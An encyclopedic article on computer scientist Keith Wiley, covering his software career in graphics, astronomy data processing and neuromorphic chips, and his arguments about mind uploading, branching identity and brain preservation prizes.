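# Keith Wiley: computer scientist and writer on mind uploading

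## Who is Keith Wiley, and what has he done as a computer scientist?

Keith Wiley is an American computer scientist who builds brain-mapping software at the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, and has written about mind uploading since the 1990s. Mind uploading is the hypothetical process of moving a person's mind from the brain to another physical system, usually a computer. Proposals usually involve whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Building one from a scanned brain would require at least a good approximation of that brain's connectome, the complete map of the connections between its neurons.

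Wiley gained readers by writing about mind uploading. He published a book, *A Taxonomy and Metaphysics of Mind-Uploading*, in 2014 and a journal paper with the neuroscientist Randal Koene in 2016. Interviewers have sought him out since the book appeared, and he lists a Huffington Post panel in 2015 and a series of conversations with the interviewer Adam Ford that ran into 2024. His interest predates the book. Interalia Magazine's *Archive of Author* names him as an original member of the Mind Uploading Research Group, an online community that dates to the mid-1990s. He also advises the Brain Preservation Foundation and has spoken at workshops of Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes whole brain emulation.

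Wiley's paid work has been in software, and much of it has involved aligning sets of images too large for a single machine to handle easily and extracting usable results from them.

### From psychology to programming

Wiley earned a bachelor's degree in psychology from the University of Maryland, College Park, in December 1997. He concentrated on biopsychology, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Keith Wiley*, an outdated biography that still lists an astronomy job he left in 2012. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Keith Wiley*, which is also outdated but lists a later employer, traces his interest in uploading to that degree and his experience with neural networks.

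Wiley already had a programming job when he graduated. According to the résumé on his website, he worked at The Institute for Genomic Research from September 1997 to August 1999. He wrote C++ tools there for DNA sequencing and for "closure", which means filling the gaps in a partly assembled genome.

He then moved to the University of New Mexico for graduate study in computer science. He taught C++ for six semesters, and in 2001 and 2002 he worked on a project with Sandia National Laboratories that used genetic programming to evolve control programs for an unpowered robotic glider. Genetic programming mutates and recombines programs over many generations and keeps the ones that perform best. He received his master's degree in December 2003 and his doctorate in July 2006, and stayed on from January to May 2007 to teach a course in data structures and algorithms.

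During these years, Wiley wrote Keith's Image Stacker as a hobby. Amateur astronomers used the program to combine many short exposures into one better picture. *Astronomy* magazine ran his article on the technique in December 2003, and *Sky & Telescope* reviewed the software in August 2004.

### Druid: drawing without layers

Wiley's doctoral work was about computer drawing. Programs such as Adobe Illustrator keep shapes in layers, so for any two shapes, one is above the other and covers it wherever they overlap. In *Representation of Interwoven Surfaces in 2 1/2D Drawing*, Wiley and Williams (2006) explain that layers impose a directed acyclic graph on the shapes, which means that a chain of "above" arrows can never lead back to the shape where it started. Drawing two linked Olympic rings requires such a loop. The blue ring passes over the yellow one at one place and under it at another,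 so each is above the other, and no ordering of the layers can represent them.

An artist can fake the effect by copying a piece of the lower ring and pasting it precisely over the upper one, which Wiley and Williams call a spoof. The result looks right until somebody moves a ring. A commercial program, Real-Draw Pro 3, went further by letting the user mark out a region and push the top shape down inside it. But it gave each shape a single place in the list of layers, so it couldn't represent a shape that overlaps itself.

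Wiley's program, Druid, stores a drawing as a labeled knot diagram rather than in layers. His doctoral adviser, Lance Williams, had already developed this representation, which is provably sufficient for every scene of this kind. An ordinary knot diagram is a flat projection of closed curves, with a mark at each crossing to show which curve runs on top. In the labeled version, the curves are the edges of surfaces. Each edge has an arrow that shows which side its surface lies on, and each stretch of edge between two crossings has a depth, the number of surfaces between that stretch and the viewer.

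A labeling is legal if every crossing in the diagram follows one rule. The upper edge must have the same depth, *x*, on both sides of the crossing, because the lower surface doesn't cover it. The lower edge must have some depth *y* outside the upper surface and depth *y* + 1 beneath it, and *y* must be at least *x*, or the lower edge would not be lower. A legal labeling describes surfaces that could exist, and Druid can color them in.

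The user clicks on a crossing to change which surface is on top. When disc A lies on top of disc B and their edges cross twice, the depth of B's edge rises from 0 to 1 at the first crossing, where it goes under A, and falls back to 0 at the second, where it comes out. If the user clicks on the first crossing to put B on top there, B's edge no longer gains a level at that crossing but still loses one at the second, so it returns to its starting point one level off. This is impossible for a real surface, so the second crossing must flip too. Druid applies this test, which Wiley and Williams call the zero integration rule, to each edge it has to relabel.

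In a busier drawing, one click can set off many such repairs, and there may be several legal ways to make them. Druid searches for the labeling that differs least from the previous one, counting a point for every crossing that flips and every depth that changes. This assumes the user wanted the requested change and as little else as possible. The number of candidates can make this search difficult. Wiley and Williams count 1, 16 and 110,592 possible labelings for three small example drawings of growing complexity. To limit the search, the program drops any line of search that already has more differences than the best answer so far. It also starts close to the click and widens the area one crossing at a time. On a 1.6 GHz Power Mac, six sample flips took median times of 0.04 to 0.68 seconds, with nine trials each.

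In his dissertation, *Druid*, Wiley (2006) adds a shortcut for crossings that can only flip together, such as the two crossings of the discs. Once Druid has sorted a drawing's crossings into groups that must flip together, it can flip a whole group without searching.

Wiley and Williams say that a novice can make complex drawings with Druid, but the evidence in their conference paper is running times and sample artwork, with no user trial. The argument from the design is still a good one, because one click does what would otherwise take careful copying and pasting. The samples in *Druid*, on Wiley's website, include a design for the mosaic on his kitchen island.

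### Stacking the sky

Wiley moved to Seattle in 2007 and held two posts at the University of Washington. From May 2007 to February 2010 he worked at the Applied Physics Laboratory on the Sonar Simulation Toolkit, which models underwater sound by the paths it takes between source and receiver, and on software that captured and analyzed signals in real time. From February 2010 to January 2012 he was a research scientist in the astronomy department, in Andrew Connolly's group, which was preparing for the LSST, a very large telescope survey.

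The task was image coaddition, which means aligning and stacking many exposures of the same patch of sky to bring out faint objects. Keith's Image Stacker did the same thing for amateurs on a much smaller scale. A galaxy sits in the same place in every exposure while the noise varies at random, so adding exposures strengthens the galaxy's signal faster than the noise. In theory, the ratio of signal to noise grows with the square root of the number of exposures. *Astronomy in the Cloud* (Wiley, Connolly and colleagues, 2010) shows a stack of 79 exposures with a ratio about nine times that of a single exposure, close to the predicted 8.9. The stack clearly shows objects that are invisible in the single exposure.

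The arithmetic is simple, but the group expected the LSST to produce 60 petabytes of data over ten years. They therefore tried Hadoop, free software that uses a scheme called MapReduce to spread a job over many ordinary computers. An astronomer asks for a piece of sky in a particular color band. In the map step, each computer takes images one at a time, discards those in the wrong band or place, and reprojects the rest onto a common grid. In the reduce step, a single process adds up the reprojected images, pixel by pixel, and records how many exposures cover each point. Almost all the calculation is in the reprojection, which can be done on thousands of images in parallel, so using one process for the adding slows the job very little.

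Their test set was about 100,000 Sloan Digital Sky Survey images of a heavily photographed strip of sky, which took up 250 GB compressed. They ran two requests on a cluster of about 400 machines, one covering a square about a degree on a side and the other about a quarter of a degree, and tried several ways of feeding in the images.

| How the images reached the cluster | Images read, large request | Minutes, large request | Minutes, small request |
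|---|---|---|---|
| Separate files, no filter (estimate) | 100,058 | 315 | 194 |
| Separate files, filtered by name | 13,415 | 42 | 25.9 |
| Bundled at random | 100,058 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| Bundled by camera detector, filtered | 13,335 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Database lookup, random bundles | 3,885 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Database lookup, bundles by detector | 3,885 | 4.1 | 2.2 |

The second and third rows show how much time went to opening files. Filtering by file name cut the input to about 13,000 images, yet the job still took 42 minutes. Hadoop spent about 30 of those minutes locating every file through a series of network requests, one after another, while the cluster processed no images. When the group packed the images into a small number of large indexed bundles, the time fell to 9.2 minutes, even though the computers had to look at all 100,000 images again.

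Sorting the bundles by the camera's 30 detectors let the system use the filter again, this time to skip whole bundles, which cut the running time by another half. The last refinement was a separate database that picked out exactly the 3,885 images the large request needed. It disappointed them because it saved almost no time, since discarding an irrelevant image takes very little.

The measured speedup is thus about tenfold, from 42 minutes to 4. The higher starting figure of 315 minutes was calculated by multiplication, without running that version. The timings varied widely because other researchers were using the same cluster. The system also left out one step of a full coaddition, matching the amount of blur across exposures.

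Wiley and colleagues also report that their system processed markedly more pixels per minute than Montage, an established program for combining sky images, but this claim needs more caution. Their preprint equates the 100,000 files with 300 million pixels, or 3,000 pixels per file. Yet the same files total about 600 GB uncompressed, or roughly 6 MB each, which is consistent with images of a few million pixels. The preprint therefore probably undercounts the pixels, which would understate their system's speed, so the conclusion may well hold. Even so, the comparison is hard to use because they do not say what hardware Montage ran on.

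The survey they were preparing for, now the Legacy Survey of Space and Time at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, officially began in June 2026 (UW News, *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky*, 2026). The telescope resumed observing on November 26 after a repair to the camera's cooling system (Rubin Observatory, *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)*, 2026).

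### Industry, machine learning and neuromorphic chips

Hadoop skills were in demand outside astronomy, and Wiley's helped him move into industry. He joined Slalom Consulting in February 2012 as a consultant on large-scale data processing. He spent his last eight months there, until July 2013, on a placement at the travel company Expedia.

Wiley did most of his professional machine-learning work after he left the university. The coaddition paper, from his time there, lists new learning algorithms for spotting and classifying anomalies as future work. From August 2013 to September 2016 he worked at Atigeo, a Seattle data company, where he built systems that made predictions with random forests. A random forest trains many decision trees on varied samples of the data and combines their votes. Wiley wrote one version that ran across a cluster and another that also showed which features the predictions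 depended on.

Wiley spent a little over a year at Integris Software, where he built data pipelines for a product that helped companies comply with European privacy law. From December 2017 to October 2023 he worked on soccer as a data scientist at S3 Global and Seattle Sport Sciences. He managed the installation of cameras in professional stadiums and wrote software that checked about 25 simultaneous high-resolution video streams for faults during matches. He also wrote programs that worked out the movement of the ball and the position and attention of the players, and turned the results into reports for club owners and managers. He describes his role in the company's computer-vision and machine-learning system as support, and much of the work he lists is data handling and geometry.

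Alongside these jobs he experimented with neuromorphic chips, processors which, like the brain, spread memory and calculation over many simple units. In the 2015 Emerj interview *Thinking Outside the Body*, he called such chips a step toward more brain-like hardware. *Introduction to Neuromorphic Computing* (Wiley, 2016) describes a software emulator he wrote for the CM1K, a General Vision chip with 1,024 artificial neurons.

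Each neuron on the CM1K stores an example pattern of up to 256 bytes and a radius. When a new pattern arrives, all the neurons simultaneously measure its distance from their stored patterns. A neuron fires if the new pattern falls within its radius, and the closest neuron that fires normally supplies the answer. During training, the chip stores the new pattern in an unused neuron if no neuron fires with the right answer. If a neuron fires with the wrong answer, the chip shrinks that neuron's radius until it excludes the pattern.

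The emulator's best error rate on a standard collection of handwritten digits was 12.2%. Other methods usually had error rates of 1 to 2%, and the worst on the list Wiley consulted was 12.0%. He had used only the first 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, but he doubted that this explained the gap. The emulator did much better on two simpler problems, identifying species of iris from four measurements and distinguishing poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. Wiley concluded that the chips could save a lot of energy and time, but that the technology was still young and the affordable models were limited in what they could learn.

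He later moved to real hardware, the NM500, a related chip with 576 neurons. In *NM500 Neuromorphic Classification of Ships in Satellite Imagery* (October 2018), Wiley reports that the chip was 97% accurate at picking out images that contained ships, although he had to shrink each image from 19,200 bytes to 256 to fit it in. In May 2020 he ran four boards in parallel, with a total of 16,128 neurons, to classify butterfly photographs. *NM500 Neuromorphic Classification of Leeds Butterfly* reports an accuracy of 93.4% and a speedup of 3.1 times over one board. These results are respectable for small, cheap devices but only a modest step toward a brain, because a neuron on these chips does little more than compare a pattern with one it has stored.

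### The Allen Institute

Wiley joined the Allen Institute in April 2024, and for the first time his job matched his interest in the brain. The institute lists him as a Connectomics Service Engineer in its Neural Dynamics division. Connectomics is the mapping of connections between neurons, which in practice involves cutting brain tissue into extremely thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope, and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. On his résumé, Wiley lists software and data support for slices collected on tape by an automated cutting machine, and for the three-dimensional reconstruction that follows. The subject is new to him, but the work resembles his earlier work because computers must again align and combine a huge set of images before anyone can study what is in them.

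The research interests Wiley lists on his staff page go well beyond data support. He wants to develop scalable ways to obtain, process and model brain scans, preferably using electron microscopy to image either separate slices or the exposed face of a block of tissue as a machine shaves it away. His stated goal is to build structural and functional models of neural processing and brain behavior that are "full-scale (or as large as possible)". Such a model of one particular brain would come close to a whole brain emulation, though he does not use that term there. He also wants to decode what neural circuits do, which a wiring map alone may not reveal.

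## How did he come to mind uploading, and what does he argue?

Wiley says he discovered mind uploading in 1997, when he read a nonfiction book that he credits to "Earl and Cox". He probably means *Beyond Humanity*, by Gregory Paul and Earl Cox. The Mind Uploading Research Group already existed by then. Joe Strout (1996) announced in *Get Involved* in July 1996 that he had "tentatively formed" the group, and he asked for volunteers to skim journals, write simulation software, follow scanner technology and supply biological data. If Wiley's date is right, "original member" can only mean that he joined early.

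Wiley first wrote at length about mind uploading in *The Transference*, a novel he finished in early 1998. Its main character is a garage hacker who works out how to upload a mind. In *Writing*, the list of works on his website, Wiley recalls that a few literary agents showed interest but nobody published it.

His 2014 book, *A Taxonomy and Metaphysics of Mind-Uploading*, opens by classifying hypothetical uploading procedures into nested, numbered groups. Wiley thinks of these scenarios as a laboratory where readers can test whether a theory about what uploading does to a person gives sensible answers. The rest of the book presents his own theory, branching identity, and applies it to some of the scenarios.

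Most of the debate concerns two procedures. In scan-and-copy, technicians slice and scan a preserved brain, then use the scan to rebuild it in another system. In gradual replacement, artificial devices replace the neurons bit by bit inside the head. Both procedures normally destroy the original brain. Nondestructive uploading would leave the original person alive alongside the upload, the resulting person who runs on the new system.

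### The argument with Koene

In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2016), Wiley and Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, argue that it is inconsistent to trust gradual replacement but reject scan-and-copy. Many people hold both opinions. They expect to live through gradual replacement, but they expect scan-and-copy to kill them and produce somebody else with their memories.

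They argue against a specific version of the preference, held by people who concede that both procedures would work perfectly and still call one of them death. To keep the comparison clean, Wiley and Koene suppose that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. The scan-and-copy team therefore builds a physical network of artificial neurons instead of running a simulation on an ordinary computer.

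They then introduce a third procedure, instantaneous replacement. Billions of tiny devices enter the brain, and each finds a neuron and learns to behave like it. Somebody then flips a master switch, and all the devices take over at once. Wiley and Koene argue that this procedure doesn't differ in any way that matters from either scan-and-copy or gradual replacement.

Scan-and-copy seems to differ from instantaneous replacement because the new brain is somewhere else. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, whom Wiley and Koene quote, object that a person would have to jump from brain to computer without crossing the space between. Wiley and Koene reply that replacement inside the head involves jumps too, even when it is gradual, because a device can't occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces. The device sits perhaps 10 to 100 microns away, and the neuron's function stops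 in one place and starts in the other.

A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the jumps total 860 kilometers at 10 microns each, or 8,600 kilometers at 100 microns. (Wiley's later figure of "tens to hundreds of kilometers", in a 2019 essay, is too low for the distances and neuron count he gives there.) The total is striking but proves little, because no single thing travels that far. The argument depends only on each handover being a jump.

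Wiley and Koene argue that anyone who still thinks distance matters has to say how much is too much. A sharp limit would mean that a person survives a move of some exact length but dies if it is slightly longer, although the resulting brain is identical. A gradual fading would mean that some of these identical brains contain 30% of the old person and 70% of a new one, and Wiley and Koene doubt that the idea of a fraction of a new person makes sense. They also find it suspicious that the distances people consider safe are the ones too small to see.

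This is a good answer to Corabi and Schneider's demand for an unbroken path, at least when the demand comes from someone who accepts gradual replacement. But that person can reply that the person being uploaded depends on the whole brain, which doesn't jump when one of its neurons does. The reply no longer depends on distance but on the replacement being piecemeal, which the second half of the argument addresses.

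Wiley and Koene also vary the speed of replacement. Replacing 86 billion neurons in 100 days means replacing about 10,000 every second, and doing it in one day means replacing about a million every second. Anyone who thinks a person survives gradual replacement but not instantaneous replacement must again choose between an arbitrary limit and a puzzling blend of surviving and not surviving. The philosopher David Chalmers had already described this range of speeds. Wiley and Koene's contribution was to connect it to the argument about distance.

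If both halves of the argument hold, a person survives either both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy or neither. Wiley and Koene argue for survival in both cases, but they support this conclusion separately and more loosely, with examples of things that outlast their matter. Human bodies replace most of their material over the years, and a thousand copies of a book still count as one book.

Wiley thinks the choice between gradual replacement and scan-and-copy could have practical consequences. He expects uploading to arrive one day but thinks it is still some way off (Faggella, 2015, *Can Consciousness Be Uploaded?*). Wiley (2019) writes in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* that gradual replacement, if it is possible at all, may take centuries longer to develop than scan-and-copy. If rejecting scan-and-copy is a philosophical mistake, people who refuse it in the meantime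 will die because of that mistake.

### Why speed might matter after all

The most direct reply comes from Clas Weber, a philosopher at the University of Western Australia. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber (2025) argues that someone can reasonably expect to survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy. He disputes the argument about speed but not the one about distance, and starts with ordinary objects. A car that gets a new part now and then remains the same car, but if mechanics threw out every part and assembled the same model from new ones, the result would be a different car. Speed seems to matter for cars and trees, so Wiley and Koene need to explain why it doesn't matter for people.

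Weber traces the difference to immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its later ones. During gradual replacement, a few new neurons join a brain that still consists mostly of established parts. They work alongside those parts and become established themselves. In instantaneous replacement, no established part is left to produce the brain's next state.

He illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as established after three units of time. If one part changes per unit, then after ten units three parts are still new, and established parts do 97% of the causal work. The figure is 85% at five parts per unit, 70% at ten, and zero if all 100 change at once.

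The three units are an assumption, and much of the argument depends on it. An artificial neuron that behaves exactly like the old one does its full share of work from the first moment. Weber says that the new neuron becomes established by taking part in the brain's activity, but he doesn't say how long that takes or what physical change marks it. This objection doesn't affect his argument against instantaneous replacement, because such a replacement leaves no old parts in the brain.

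Weber also denies that identical end products settle the question of identity. Nobody should regard a perfect duplicate of someone as the same person if it has no causal connection to them. Causal history must therefore matter, and the disagreement is over which kind. Scan-and-copy does leave a causal link, since the upload thinks as it does because of the structure the scanner recorded. Any such link is enough on what Weber calls the wide view, but he relies on the narrow view, which he considers standard and which requires the link to run through a single continuing brain.

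Weber accepts that his position requires either a sharp limit or borderline cases of survival. But anyone who thinks that a car survives slow replacement and not sudden replacement already has that problem. Wiley and Koene had argued against a comparison with the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. They wrote that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, whereas the question about uploading is whether the two ends of the range differ at all. The distinction is fair, but Weber offers an independent reason to think the ends do differ.

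Weber's paper shows that the preference for gradual replacement is not a fallacy. But it gives someone who holds the wide view, as Wiley in effect does, less reason to adopt that preference. Wiley lists no reply to Weber among his writings, though the list is incomplete and omits an essay he published in 2023.

### Two people with one past

The paper with Koene sets aside nondestructive uploading, the case that troubles people most. Two people leave the clinic, and both remember walking in. They are in different rooms and soon have different thoughts, so they are not the same person. By the ordinary logic of identity, they can't both be the patient. Bauer's *The Problem of Smith* (2025) uses a thought experiment about multiplied identity to examine the inventor Ray Kurzweil's idea of immortality through uploading. Many people conclude from such cases that an upload is only ever a copy, even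 when the original brain is gone.

Wiley and Koene argue that duplication is no reason to prefer gradual replacement. The 2014 taxonomy includes procedures carried out inside the head that build a second brain and leave the biological one unharmed. Both procedures therefore raise the question of which resulting person is the original. Wiley answers it with branching identity, the view that one person can continue as two or more later people, none of them more original than the others.

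*Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (Wiley, 2023) avoids the contradiction by treating personal identity as a one-way relation, unlike identity in mathematics. The relation runs backward through memory, from a later person to an earlier one. Both people remember lying down on the scanner bed, so both were the patient, but it doesn't follow that they are now the same person.

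This view is consistent, but a patient about to undergo the procedure will want to know which of the two people he will be, and Wiley calls such questions badly formed. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered similar cases and concluded that identity matters less than psychological continuity, which he called Relation R. Wiley relies on a similar relation but prefers to call it "identity". An opponent could accept everything Wiley says about the two people's memories and still deny that he is talking about identity.

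Wiley's best argument is about language. People often say of nondestructive uploading that "you" would go on looking out of your old eyes while a copy woke up elsewhere. Wiley objects that this use of "you" assumes the patient's identity stays with the person in the old body, which is the point in dispute. He retells the story with person B in the biological body and person U in the upload's body. Both feel continuous with the patient, but only B feels that the procedure failed. Told this way, the story gives no reason to believe B over U. This removes a bad argument for favoring B, though B might still have a better claim for some other reason, such as having the same brain.

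Neither the upload (U) nor the person in the old body (B) can settle the question by looking around. Technicians could build U's room to match the scanning room and put virtual-reality goggles on B. U would then notice no change, while B would seem to teleport. Wiley concludes that the two could not be sure which of them was which. That is true, but the clinic's staff would know which body was the old one. No instrument could detect whether having the old body makes someone the original, which is why Wiley wants to drop the idea.

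### What has to continue

In his 2019 essay, Wiley separates four kinds of break that might threaten a person's identity.

| Procedure | Break in location | Break in matter | Break in time | Break in brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan-and-copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual replacement | Only neuron by neuron | No | No | No |
| Freezing and reviving the original brain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
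| Instant teleportation using new matter | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Wiley's medical evidence comes from patients whose bodies were deeply cooled. Surgeons sometimes do this to protect the brain, and doctors have revived people who drowned in icy water and cooled to below 14°C. Neurons stop working at about 21°C, so Wiley infers that no neuron fired for an hour in one such patient. Nobody treats these patients as replacements for people who died. The cases are strong evidence against the view that a person ends when brain activity stops. They support scan-and-copy much less, because the patients kept the same brain, made of the same matter, throughout.

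Some critics answer that a trace of activity may have survived. Wiley replies with a story in which Alice and Bob are both revived after drowning, and anyone who cools to 12°C counts as a copy. The hospital records Alice at 12°C and Bob at 13°C, so everyone, including Alice, regards her as a copy for decades, until somebody discovers both readings were wrong. Nobody had noticed any difference, and Wiley concludes that the supposed fact about who is a copy doesn't matter. But people care about some facts they can't detect by inspection, such as whether a painting is the original or a perfect forgery.

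The philosopher Barry Dainton has a more careful theory, developed partly with Tim Bayne. He ties identity to the stream of experience, but requires only that the capacity for experience last, as it does in a sleeping or deeply cooled patient. Wiley calls this a reasonable way to bridge the gap in experience, but thinks memory should bridge it instead. They disagree most sharply about an imagined machine that moves a person's psychology, including all their memories, elsewhere while their stream of experience continues unbroken. Dainton finds it obvious that the person goes with the stream, while Wiley finds it just as obvious that the person goes with the memories.

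Dainton supports his view by pointing to dreams, in which people can have little psychological connection to their waking selves yet remain the same people. Wiley answers that people remember their dreams afterward. But people forget many dreams, and a theory based on memory can't easily explain who had those.

Wiley's larger argument for basing identity on memory is that people have no other evidence of who they are. A person who wakes up tomorrow will know who she is only because she remembers. That may well be right about how people know who they are, but it doesn't show what makes them who they are. Someone with perfectly convincing implanted memories of another person's life would have the same evidence. Wiley accepts a related consequence, that the case for lost identity is stronger for patients with severe amnesia or dementia than for any upload.

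Wiley uses a comparison with music to make branching seem less strange. Copying out a score of Beethoven's Fifth doesn't create a second symphony. He holds that a person, like a symphony, is a pattern, and that a brain or a computer can embody it. In his view, two bodies embody the same pattern just after nondestructive uploading. As their experiences diverge, the pattern splits into two that share a history.

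The comparison explains how one thing can be in two places, but it explains survival less well. Wiley holds that patterns are eternal and exist even when nothing embodies them. If so, the patient's pattern would outlast even an ordinary death with no upload. But the patient hopes to go on having experiences, which requires a working brain or computer, and the comparison leaves open whether the upload's experiences would be the patient's own.

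Wiley's second novel about uploading, *Contemplating Oblivion* (2024), is set a million years from now. People in the novel beam a file of their brain state to another star while they carry on at home. In an article with the same title, Wiley explains that everyone in this society accepts the traveler and the one who stayed as equal continuations of the same person, and that when the traveler returns, they can merge and keep both sets of memories.

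A patient at a real clinic might have no such option. The person still in the old body would remember hoping to become an upload and would find that nothing had changed. In the 2023 essay, Wiley treats this as a practical problem and advises anyone who wants to avoid it to choose destructive uploading, "confident of their survival". The advice is sound if branching identity is true, but otherwise a patient who follows it would die.

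## What has he done for Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation?

Scan-and-copy requires a way to preserve a brain and a way to turn a scan of it into a working emulation. Wiley has helped two nonprofits: the Brain Preservation Foundation, which is concerned with preservation, and Carboncopies, which is concerned with emulation.

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist, and John Smart founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, which wants hospitals to offer long-term brain preservation as a standard procedure. It is best known for two prizes for preserving the fine structure of a whole brain. Carboncopies, which Koene co-founded, works on brain emulation. Its volunteers run workshops and journal clubs, keep a research roadmap and develop ways to test brain models. Hayworth is also on its board.

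Wiley became an adviser to the Brain Preservation Foundation around the start of 2015, and by February 2016 he was signing its blog posts as a fellow. The foundation notes that its fellows don't necessarily share its opinions. In June 2026 its list of advisers, *BPF Advisory Board*, still included him but gave his employer as Atigeo, which he left in 2016, so the list is weak evidence that he is still active at the foundation.

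Wiley was a board member and director of communications at Carboncopies by February 2018. He was still on the board in July 2026, according to Carboncopies' *Meet Our Team*, but Jason Wong had taken over communications. The newest piece Carboncopies lists under Wiley's name is his 2023 essay.

### The preservation prizes

According to Preserving Hope's *The Brain Preservation Foundation*, the prizes required every connection between neurons to stay intact and traceable under an electron microscope, in a brain that would keep for more than 100 years. A team from the company 21st Century Medicine, led by Aurelia Song, won both prizes with the same method.

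The foundation awarded the first prize, $26,735, in February 2016 for a rabbit brain. In *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize*, it reported that Shawn Mikula of the Max Planck Institute had come extremely close with a mouse brain, using chemicals and plastic instead of cold. It awarded the second prize in March 2018 for a pig brain.

The foundation had an interest in the outcome. It had helped fund the winning experiments, as it acknowledges in *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*, and Hayworth was one of the two judges of the rabbit prize. But the other judge was Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist, and the team had published its method in *Cryobiology*, as Prisco (2016) reports in *The Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Has Been Won*.

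In *Implications of the BPF large mammal brain preservation prize*, Wiley (2018) describes the cryonics procedure that the method improves on. Cryonics companies store people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them. The brain begins to decay immediately, so technicians must cool it fast, but freezing water forms ice crystals that cut through the tissue. To prevent this, they pump in antifreeze chemicals that let the water set like glass. In their hurry, they pump hard and use high concentrations, which draws water out of the cells and shrinks and deforms the brain. Wiley doubts that the wiring between brain regions survives this, and suggests that "cadavers" may be a better word than "patients" for the people in storage.

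The winning method begins at room temperature with glutaraldehyde, a tissue fixative that laboratories have used for decades. It links the brain's proteins together and stops all metabolism. The fixed brain keeps for weeks, so technicians can add the antifreeze and cool it hundreds of times more slowly, and can pause for days to check the tissue. Electron microscope images show the gaps between neurons and the packets of signaling chemicals beside them.

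However, glutaraldehyde is lethal and its effect is irreversible, so a brain preserved this way can't be thawed and woken. Wiley therefore sees uploading as the only realistic hope of revival, since repairing the tissue would take nanotechnology that may prove impossible.

His conclusions grew bolder between the two prizes. Wiley (2016), in *Implications of the BPF small mammal brain preservation prize*, expected the technique to help neuroscientists study the wiring of whole brains and perhaps to improve organ storage, but called uploading "utterly speculative". Two years later he suggested that historians might regard the pig prize as the start of an era in which people could survive into an otherwise unreachable future. The pig result showed that the method works on a larger and more complex brain, but not whether anyone could read a memory from such a brain or revive its owner.

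Wiley's case for revival rests on his view that identity is based on memory and on the claim that the brain stores memories in its connections. The prizes showed only that the connections can survive storage. Most neuroscientists think that connections hold long-term memories, but the physical details are unsettled. Carboncopies' *Brain Preservation to Reconstruction* (2018), the program for a workshop on the pig prize, included the question of what else might store memory but is not preserved by current methods.

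The two organizations now offer $100,000 to the first person who decodes a nontrivial memory from a static map of connections alone. Nobody had won the prize by December 2025, although the organizations had just given four $25,000 awards for progress toward it. Carboncopies' *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation* reports that Lin and colleagues (2026) found that mice kept their memories after a hibernation-like state removed about half the synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. This could mean that memories tolerate a lot of damage, which would help preservation, or that many of the connections in a scan have little to do with the memory a researcher is looking for.

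The foundation's advisers disagree about whether preservation could ever save anyone. In Conscious Entities' *Brain Preservation Prize* (2018), one adviser admired the achievement but doubted that it would ever lead to personal survival. Another, Susan Blackmore, asked in the title of an article how a preserved brain could ever be "you". Wiley and the psychiatrist Michael Cerullo wrote a reply for the Brain Preservation Foundation (2018).

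### Workshops and talks

As communications director, Wiley wrote up Carboncopies' workshops for general readers. In *Transcending Biology*, Wiley (2018) summarizes the roadmap session of a workshop held that January, at which scientists described tools for mapping and repairing brains. Tony Zador labels neurons with random DNA sequences, so finding the same sequence in a distant part of the brain shows that the neuron reaches there. Adam Marblestone presented a technique that swells brain tissue until an ordinary light microscope can make out its smallest features. Theodore Berger was developing an implant that learns how the hippocampus changes the signals passing through it and can then do the job of damaged tissue.

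Wiley observed that replacing every region with such an implant would amount to whole brain emulation. He concluded that the technology is "practically destined to come to fruition", given enough interest, funding and commitment. He extrapolated a long way from an experimental implant for one region. Berger's device also learns from a living brain's activity, and a preserved brain has none.

Wiley spoke at the next workshop, which Carboncopies held online and in Palo Alto, California, on April 29, 2018. His talk, "Why a Whole Brain Emulation from Your Preserved Brain Is Probably You", drew on his book and his paper with Koene to argue against the idea that an upload is only a copy. Wiley (2018) records in *From Brain Preservation to Reconstruction* that the closing panel suggested treating survival as a partial chance instead of a plain success or failure. This fits the "probably" in his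 title if it means that survival is uncertain, but if it means that someone could partly survive, it conflicts with his paper with Koene, which questions whether partial survival makes sense.

In another talk, Jonathan Gornet of New York University described simulating a motion-detecting circuit in a fruit fly's brain, first with every branch of each neuron and then with one simple function per neuron. The simpler model ran 40 times faster and behaved almost identically, so an emulation may be able to leave out a lot of biological detail, at least for some circuits.

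In June 2020 Wiley turned his 2019 essay on the stream of consciousness into slides and presented them to the Carboncopies journal club. He also gave the Carboncopies podcast an interview about his book. A later episode, *Why WBE From Your Preserved Brain is Probably You*, returned to the subject of his April talk.

### The reply to Bonilla

Wiley made his fullest case that uploading is feasible in a reply to the philosopher of science Jesús Zamora Bonilla, whose article *Your mind will never be uploaded to a computer* appeared in Mapping Ignorance in September 2017. *Response to J. Bonilla's 'Your mind will never be uploaded'* (Wiley, 2018) addresses the article's claims one by one.

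Bonilla accepts that a perfect physical copy of a person would have the same thoughts and feelings, but he denies that this makes the mind information. The copy would also digest food, he argues, and nobody says digestion is information or that an electronic copy would digest. Wiley answers that a simulated creature really would digest from its own point of view, while an outside observer would see information processing. But this assumes the creature has a point of view, which is what a skeptic doubts. Bonilla had left the question "for another time".

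Wiley also misreads a remark about quantum computers. Bonilla says in passing that storing and processing a brain's data might require one. Wiley takes him to be repeating Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory that the brain itself depends on quantum effects, and replies that most of the discussion has gone against that theory. He adds that engineers could use quantum computers if necessary, which answers Bonilla's point as long as such machines can be built on the required scale.

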